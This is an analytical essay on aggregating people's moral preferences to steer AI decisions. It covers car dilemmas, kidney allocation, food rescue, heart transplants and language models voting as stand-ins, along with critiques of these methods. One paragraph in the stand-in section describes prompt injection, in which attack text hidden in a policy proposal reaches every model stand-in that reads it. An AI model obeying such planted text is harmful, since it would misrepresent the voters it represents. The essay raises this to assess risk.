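A stand-in might also favor the answer the model gives when it isn't told whom to represent. Dickerson and colleagues asked language models for their own choices among the eight patient profiles in the survey by Freedman and colleagues. In that survey, the Borda count and the majority had disagreed about a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks and a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. The 30-year-old won 53 percent of all comparisons in DeepSeek-R1's answers and the 70-year-old won 47 percent, while in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers the 70-year-old led by 72 percent to 27. If stand-ins give these default answers when they know little about a person, the choice of supplier could decide a close case.

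These results show only that the models have different defaults. To find out whether stand-ins lean toward those defaults, a designer has to collect both the votes a model predicts for people and the votes it would cast itself, then check whether the prediction errors favor the model's own choices. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers collected both by having a model predict votes on policy proposals from written biographies of voters, and separately asking it which proposals it would support.

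They also compared two instructions, one for a "delegate," who votes as the person would, and one for a "trustee," who considers the person's long-term interests. The vote sometimes changed with the instruction. A trustee could vote against the person's stated view and still be following its instruction, so describing its vote as a prediction of the person's own would be misleading.

### How a person could correct a stand-in

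A person represented by a language model could see everything the model receives: the profile, past answers, any interview transcript and the instructions. They could not look at a graph of the model's weights, as participants in Pittsburgh did with theirs. Majumdar and colleagues ask who should decide what this material includes and whether citizens will keep control of it. At a minimum, people would need to be able to correct or delete information about themselves.

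Voters would also need to see how the stand-in votes on new cases before its votes count. Simple changes to a case can reveal more than the model's written reasons. For example, a woman could remove her gender from the profile or reverse the order of the options, and see whether any votes change. Gudiño and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes matched less than 70 percent of the time when the order changed.

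Instructing a model to avoid a mistake may not fix it. Qi and colleagues added an instruction not to underrepresent the voting preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community. For the 2020 election, this roughly doubled Claude's error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the sample included only 89 of them. They also directly adjusted the internal activity of Llama, a smaller model. Most of the votes that changed moved toward the Democrat, and the overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points. A person who corrects a stand-in therefore has to test it again on cases not used in the correction, and needs a way to vote personally if the stand-in still gets those cases wrong.

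Because language models read text, they can also be manipulated in ways that linear models cannot. Gudiño-Rosero studied *prompt injection*, in which someone writes text designed to change a model's behavior, in systems that use language models to find consensus among people's opinions. An attack placed in the text of a policy proposal could reach every stand-in that reads it, and voters would not notice it by checking their own profiles.

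Some errors appear only when someone compares predicted and actual votes across a whole group. A man whose stand-in wrongly votes Republican can see that mistake, but not the 10-point error among men. To reveal such errors, the operator would have to keep asking a sample of people to vote for themselves and publish how their votes compare with the predictions for each group.

Gudiño and colleagues expect competition among suppliers to reduce the risk of manipulation, because people can switch to another model. But switching helps only if the other model makes different mistakes. Claude and Llama both predicted too few Democratic votes among men in all three elections.

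## What the aggregation step decides and what it can justify

The four main systems differ in much more than how they combine people's judgments:

| | Cars | Kidneys | Food | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1.3 million visitors to a website | 289 paid online workers | 23 donors, drivers, recipients and staff | 26 people, recruited through academic communities |
| What the researchers modeled | Each person's weights on 23 features | One set of scores for eight patient profiles | Each person's ranking of the organizations | Each person's weights on six outcomes |
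| How they combined the answers | Mean of the weights | Pooling, which ranks the profiles as Borda would | Borda count with group weights | Mean of the weights |
| What they fixed beforehand | The law comes first | The number of transplants comes first | Eight features, and a dispatcher decides | Six outcomes and their scales |
| Use | None known | Simulation | Replay of past donations | Simulation on past records |

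### Which choices moved the outcomes

When researchers kept the same participants and changed only the combining rule, few decisions changed. Averaging the weights instead of holding a Borda vote altered 2 to 5 percent of the car's choices. Copeland's rule would have swapped one of 28 pairs of kidney patients. On the food data, using the angular mean instead of the ordinary mean would have changed about one comparison in 150. In the heart study, almost any way of combining the 26 models would have favored the new policy over the existing one.

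Other choices had or could have had larger effects. German law would bar the car from using most of the 23 features. In the kidney exchange, the researchers put the number of transplants first, so the scores can change who gets a transplant but can't reduce how many people do. In Pittsburgh, the group weights raised the staff's share of the vote from 13 to 46 percent. Nobody has measured how many deliveries this redirected, but it gave more influence to the group that cared most about travel time.

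The choice of features matters because a model cannot use a fact it never receives, and any fact it does receive will affect its output if people react to it. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their list is contentious and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives or dies. Their system let both affect its decisions because the website's pictures showed them.

Designers of systems that allocate scarce goods usually keep the most important choice, the objective, for themselves. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) describes the standard arrangement as one in which the designer sets the objective and participants report their preferences but cannot change the objective afterward. The kidney exchange fits this description because nobody asked the 289 respondents whether to maximize the number of transplants.

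The combining rule had little effect partly because the participants agreed so much. In a sharply divided group, the rule can determine whether a minority wins 30 percent of the disputes or none.

### What someone has to settle first

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that letting society decide cannot relieve designers of ethical choices, because society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Different ways of combining individual views produce different aggregate views. Before a system can combine people's views, its designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

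The system cannot settle these questions by itself. Even a vote on who may vote would require somebody to decide who takes part. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries began with a vote among men.

Standing can change what a machine does even in ordinary cases. A self-driving car's passengers may want to arrive quickly, but driving more slowly would pollute less. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on the car's programming. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives no say to anyone else affected by the pollution.

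Some of those affected, such as animals and future generations, cannot answer a survey. Baum thinks proxies may be the only option for them. In Pittsburgh, pantry staff acted as proxies for the people who eat the food, but those people could have spoken for themselves.

People's views are also hard to measure, because one person can hold several. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car would learn to go fast from this person's driving but to save energy from their answers to a questionnaire, and either could be taken as the person's true view. In a review of 41 studies, the annual rate at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Much of this variation seemed to come from how researchers had measured the rate.

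In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to manipulate such a system by changing the values it collects. In the extreme, they could change the makeup of society itself, for instance through fertility policy or genocide. If they committed genocide, a system that faithfully followed the surviving majority would reward them for it.

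Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether a designer consults the public at all. That seems right, but consultation is still useful. Baum accepts that it can reduce how far designers impose their own views, and the Pittsburgh participants even proposed the group weights. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, to routinely decide how much each group's preferences count, so that nobody can override public input with technical arguments. Someone would still have to appoint the council, so the process always starts with a choice that nobody voted on, though that choice can be public and open to challenge.

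If combining people's views does not spare designers these decisions, it must be useful for some other reason. Four accounts of what it contributes are plausible, and each depends on different conditions.

### Canceling individual mistakes

Conitzer and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a combined judgment could be morally better than any individual's, because personal mistakes might be "washed out in the aggregate." Condorcet's jury theorem provides the mathematical basis for this hope. Suppose a dilemma has a right answer and each person independently finds it 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of 25 people will then be right about 85 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 289 people almost always.

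By the same calculation, larger groups do worse when each person is wrong more often than right. If each person finds the right answer only 45 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right 31 percent of the time, and in a group of 289 only 4 percent. So this account holds only if there is a right answer, errors are mostly independent, and people are right more often than wrong.

None of the four studies could check the last condition, since that would require knowing the right answers. Baum points out that the idea of a wise crowd depends on some standard for better results, and that using the crowd's own opinion as the standard would make the argument circular. A designer could test people on cases where hardly anyone doubts the answer, but would then have to hope that they do as well on the hard cases, which are the ones the designer wanted help with.

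Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, strongly favored saving the young over the old, while the German ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age. The number of visitors doesn't help settle which view is right, because averaging the preferences of 1.3 million people preserves any mistake they share.

Averaging removes errors caused by careless clicks and misread questions, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect. These errors misrepresent what people think, so removing them gives a more accurate picture of people's opinions, but not necessarily a better answer to the dilemma.

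### A fair compromise

The argument for a compromise is what Baum calls the procedural justification, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This argument does not require a right answer. The result is fair only if everyone with a claim to a say has one, their shares of influence are defensible, and the losing side has some reason to tolerate the outcome.

The kidney and heart studies fail the first condition. It would be odd to tell a patient who lost a tie-break that 289 strangers had reached a fair compromise, because the patient was not a party to it. A defender could answer that the whole public has a stake, since anyone might need a kidney one day. That is a good reason to survey a representative sample of the public, or to let patients take part as well, but not to rely on whoever signs up for paid tasks online.

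The car system has a similar problem. Anyone who uses a road could be a crash victim, but only people who found the website had a say in the system's decisions. Averaging their weights also gives extra influence to people who answer very consistently, and it is hard to see why they should have it.

The food system comes closest to a fair compromise. Its participants donated, drove, received or assigned the food, and they debated how much influence each group should have. All the options were respectable uses of a donation. The main objection is that clients did not take part. If they had, the result could reasonably be called a fair compromise, at least for disputes about driving time and need.

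### A forecast of the vote

Virtual democracy suggests a different account, in which the aggregation step has authority because it predicts the outcome of a vote that people would have held if they had had the time. This justification works only if the prediction is accurate for the group as a whole, people answered the survey in the same frame of mind in which they would have voted, and a vote could properly settle the question.

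Only the Pittsburgh system predicts a vote on each new case, and nobody has compared its predictions with real votes on donations. The car's average approximates a Borda vote among the models, but this doesn't show how well the models match the visitors. The heart study's average was not meant to predict a vote.

Answering the questions can change a voter's preferences. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) cites a developer whose team built a system for allocating resources. Many participants ended the process with very different priorities from those they had started with. The paper gives the example of someone who first wants resources close to home and then, after making some comparisons, begins to wonder about poverty rates and incomes. A model fitted to the early answers would predict how that person would have voted before thinking about the question. Revel and Pénigaud, writing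 about the use of AI to collect people's preferences, argue more broadly that the setting of a decision shapes what people prefer, and they warn against making the results binding.

Even a perfect forecast cannot replace a vote. If pollsters could predict an election exactly, the country would still hold it, because voters may change their minds until the last day and because the election authorizes the winner. Nobody could hold an election for every carload of bread, but people can authorize a model to vote for them, much as an absent committee member can appoint a proxy. Fifteen participants in Pittsburgh did something like this when they compared two models of themselves and chose one. The eight who left early and the visitors to the Moral Machine gave no such authorization.

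### Adding up strength of preference

In a vote, a nearly indifferent majority can defeat a small group that cares a great deal. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might give way to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. If preferences are added up by strength, the smaller group wins when its members care more than six times as much.

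Comparing how strongly different people care requires a measure of strength that means the same thing for everyone, and none of the four systems has one. The weights in the car system partly measure how consistently a person answers. Pooling the kidney answers counts each answer equally, and Borda gives every voter's ranking the same evenly spaced points. In the heart study, the researchers gave everyone's weights the same total, which assumes that everyone cares equally overall.

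Some values cannot be measured, such as the "protected" values Baum describes, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Suppose nine people slightly favor a rule, with a strength of 1 each, and a tenth considers it absolutely forbidden. An infinite strength would give the tenth person a veto, and two such people on opposite sides would leave the sum undefined. The designer therefore has to set a maximum. The rule passes by 9 to 5 if the maximum is 5, but fails by 20 to 9 if it is 20. The designer's choice of maximum determines the outcome, and either choice misrepresents the tenth person's view.

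Another reason to doubt adding up the kidney respondents' utilities is that the respondents had nothing to gain or lose. Adding up utilities makes sense when they measure what people stand to gain or lose, such as a pantry's loss when a donation goes elsewhere. Someone may believe strongly that heavy drinkers should come last, but this is an opinion about strangers, and its strength seems a poor reason to make a patient wait longer.

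### Can visitors to a website make a decision legitimate?

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to the whole car system. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Etienne, 2020) warns against using the Moral Machine to decide what cars ought to do and against the approach behind it. Rigley (2022) lists several of the reasons in a summary of the paper with the same title. The Moral Machine's visitors were unusually tech-savvy, and nothing ensured that their answers reflected what they believed was right. They also gave first reactions instead of reasoning about the dilemmas, and Etienne writes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge." In Etienne's view, people settle moral questions by debating them, and nobody decides by vote who should survive a crash. The University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by Etienne describes theories of computational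 social choice as a great danger for democracies.

This is partly an argument about legitimacy. A vote can give people a reason to accept a decision they consider mistaken, but normally only if the voters knew they were deciding something, everyone entitled to vote could do so, and there was time to argue beforehand. The Moral Machine met none of these conditions. Its visitors answered a survey, and Noothigattu and colleagues later turned their answers into votes. They write that their project began when they realized that data collected to understand people could also be used to automate decisions.

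*A Category Mistake* (2022), published on the *Blog of the APA*, criticizes the step from what people choose to what a machine should do as deriving an "ought" from an "is," a fallacy associated with David Hume. Designers can make the argument valid by adding a premise, for example that a car should do what the public favors when nothing else settles the matter. But that premise needs a defense, which a larger data set does not provide.

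Etienne's objections apply less strongly to the Pittsburgh project, where participants knew what their models were for, had experience of the problem and saw how other groups had answered, though they did not debate individual cases. For cars, Etienne would leave moral decisions to human drivers, but a driver whose brakes fail has no time to reason and debate, while people can discuss a car's rules for years in advance.

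Etienne also worries that responsibility disappears when a machine that is not a moral agent makes the choice. This risk is serious if a manufacturer can say that the public decided, but much smaller if a named authority approves the weights and is accountable for them.

### A fallback where principles run out

Noothigattu and colleagues propose voting as a last resort, not as a replacement for ethics or law. They start from the problem that nobody has a complete set of correct principles to program, and that even ethicists disagree. The best substitute, they argue, is an approximation that society can agree on. Designers can add further principles over time, and none of these has to cover every case, because the system can always fall back on the vote.

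This modular design works better with some combining rules than with others. In the example of five voters and three pantries, removing a pantry that could never have won changed the Borda winner. A new principle that excluded that pantry would unintentionally change which of the other two wins. Averaging has other faults, but it does not have this problem, so it is easier to combine with new laws.

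But the need for a fallback does not justify making it a vote, because a lottery or a fixed rule would also cover every case. Chang and colleagues propose a lottery for kidneys, and a fixed rule assigns rejected truckloads in Indiana. Neither method requires anyone's opinion of heavy drinkers or old people. Public weights are easier to defend when the options differ in important ways that a lottery would ignore, such as a pantry's need and its distance.

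### The committees that set weights now

Another defense compares these systems with current practice rather than with an ideal democracy. Committees already set such weights, often in ways that Freedman and colleagues consider opaque and ad hoc. A survey at least leaves a record of the questions, the answers and how the answers were turned into weights. Committees can also be overridden, as the lung committee was by the board in 2025.

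Unlike a fitted model, however, committee members can give reasons, hear from people who disagree and reconsider. One member of the lung committee, for example, would have answered differently after seeing the trade-offs that the ratings implied. A model fitted to that member's original answers would have kept producing the same votes.

A survey still leaves decisions to a committee. In all four systems, a few researchers decided who would answer, which facts to describe and what the answers could affect. The realistic choice is therefore between a committee that decides alone and one that consults other people in an organized way. Consulting seems better, provided that the committee publishes the answers and explains any departure from them. The lung committee did roughly this when it used ratings from 196 respondents to inform, but not determine, the weights.

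### When people reject the choices

Any consultation is limited by the options it offers. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines a system that combined families' preferences to assign children to public schools in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as far as the number of places allowed. The district wanted diverse schools and equal access to good ones, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

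A better algorithm for satisfying preferences would not have solved the problem. Robertson and Salehi report that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had gotten their first choice. Families without a car could not realistically choose a distant school that had no bus route. A council of African American parents wanted good programs in their own neighborhoods, but they could not express that by ranking the existing schools.

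Robertson and Salehi trace the failure to three assumptions: that people have fixed preferences among the available options, that these preferences contain everything relevant about their values and needs, and that some combination of them shows what is best for the group. The parallel with moral surveys is not exact, because parents were choosing for their own children and the kidney respondents were judging strangers. Robertson and Salehi also think that combining preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power and resources. They cite the Pittsburgh study as support, although its participants also could not ask for a second truck.

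Forced choices can also hide an objection to the question. Suppose 100 people choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who are otherwise identical. Sixty favor the younger patient and ten the older one. The other 30 think that age should not count, but they have to pick somebody, so they toss a coin:

| | Younger patient | Older patient | Age should not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people think | 60 | 10 | 30 |
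| What the survey records | 75 | 25 | – |

A model fitted to these answers estimates 75 percent support for the younger patient. The 30 objectors wanted a lottery, but half of their answers count as votes for deciding by age. Freedman and colleagues' first survey let people name facts that an allocation policy should ignore, but the second survey, which produced the scores, did not. The heart study's "too close to call" option was a little better, but it expresses indifference between two policies rather than rejection of both.

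Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh general factors such as distance or language programs, giving them a say over the system's settings, and organizing public deliberation. They also see a use for simulations. Matt Kasman, a doctoral student, used them in 2014 to show San Francisco officials that a proposed change in priorities would make access to education less equitable, and the officials rejected the change. Participants in the heart study also compared the predicted results of policies, but they could not propose their own.

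### Asking what people would accept

A more formal remedy is to ask people which options they could accept, as well as which they prefer. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call the result *collective consent*. Each person scores every option and sets a threshold below which they find an option unacceptable. The method then returns all the options that society can accept, which may be every option or none. Choosing among them is a separate step.

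Dong and colleagues give three grounds for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or there is a clearly better option, for example one that everybody accepts when some people reject the first.

The second ground is the most original. A group that makes up a fraction s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the whole list of options to it.

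Suppose ten people consider five rules for breaking ties between kidney patients: a lottery, waiting time, expected years of life, age, and putting patients with a criminal record last. Seven people accept the rule about criminal records, and three find it unacceptable and rank it last. A simple majority requirement would allow the rule, but a veto that depends on group size lets the three block it. A group of three must prefer more than 70 percent of the rules to the one it wants to block, and these three prefer the other four, which is 80 percent. Two people could not block it, because they would need more than 80 percent.

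This protects people who object to a particular kind of decision, whereas a proportional rule would give each side its preferred decision some of the time. The protection depends on who writes the list of rules. If someone added five rules that the three objectors considered even worse, the objectors would prefer only four rules out of ten to the one about criminal records, and they could no longer block it. The designer must also choose how much support is enough. Dong and colleagues suggest that 40 or 90 percent could be required in different settings, so Baum's point about prior decisions still applies. In the version they prefer, a minority's power to block an option depends on how many other people accept it.

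Various methods were tested on five data sets, including political elections and moral dilemmas. Methods that could violate one of the three principles in theory also did so on the real data.

If no option gets consent, what happens next depends on the case. A kidney exchange could use a lottery if people accepted it, and a food charity could leave the decision to a dispatcher, but a car with failed brakes will hit something regardless. Learning that no option gets consent is most useful before anyone builds the system, when the designers can still drop the idea. Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to build the system at all as the first collective decision in any AI project, because the people affected may find every version of it harmful.

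### How a unanimous preference can lose

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle. This is the seemingly uncontroversial requirement that if everyone prefers x to y, the group should too.

One approach combines ethical theories, first weighting each by the share of people who support it. It then adjusts the weights to the situation, because surveys use simplified dilemmas and a theory may be less reliable in a real one. For example, a theory that requires long calculations deserves less trust when a machine lacks the time to complete them.

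In one example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a hospital. The left room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under theory U, the robot judges each action by calculating its consequences. Under theory V, it follows a rule if one applies and otherwise calculates the consequences. The robot has little computing power, so it multiplies the weight of any judgment reached by calculation by 0.1 and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

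For the left room, both theories have to calculate, so their relative weights stay the same. For the right room, V can apply a rule about saving lives, and only U loses weight:

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score under theory U | 1 | 0 |
| Score under theory V | 4 | 3 |
| Original weights of U and V | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Combined score | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted weights of U and V | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
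| Combined score after adjustment | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, even though both theories score the left room one point higher. With the same weights for both rooms, it would have gone to the left one. But V gives both rooms higher scores than U does, and after the adjustment V has nearly all the weight in the right room's score and less weight than U in the left room's.

The general theorem needs two conditions. First, the circumstances must be able to shift the weights for each action to any values. Second, whenever some theory scores one action higher than some other theory scores a second action, there must be weights that make the first action win. In the proof, all theories prefer action b to action a, but theory U scores a higher than theory V scores b. Putting nearly all of a's weight on U and nearly all of b's weight on V then makes action a win. A weighted average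 meets the second condition, and both adjustment methods that Szabo and Modgil study meet the first.

Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a defect, arguing that the robot's choice reflects real differences in how far each judgment can be trusted. They compare the situation to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, men once had a higher overall admission rate although women had the higher rate within each department, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

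The comparison is only partly reassuring, because at Berkeley the overall figure was misleading for anyone asking whether departments treated women unfairly. The robot's reversal also depends on an arbitrary feature of the scores. If we subtract 3 from both of V's scores, V still prefers the left room by one point, but the combined scores become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the robot goes left. Under fixed weights, such a shift would never affect a decision. Szabo and Modgil leave open how theories should get their scores, so their method doesn't determine which version is correct.

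The cars, kidneys, food and heart systems avoid the problem because each uses the same weights for every alternative in a decision. The problem could arise if a food charity, wanting to give drivers more influence over long trips, let their views count for 90 percent when scoring distant pantries and staff views count for 90 percent when scoring near ones. Suppose the staff score a near pantry 4 and a far one 3, and the drivers score them 8 and 7. Everyone prefers the near pantry, but the far one wins with 6.6 points to 4.4. To give drivers more influence over long trips without this risk, the charity would have to set the weights once for each donation and apply them to every pantry on the list.
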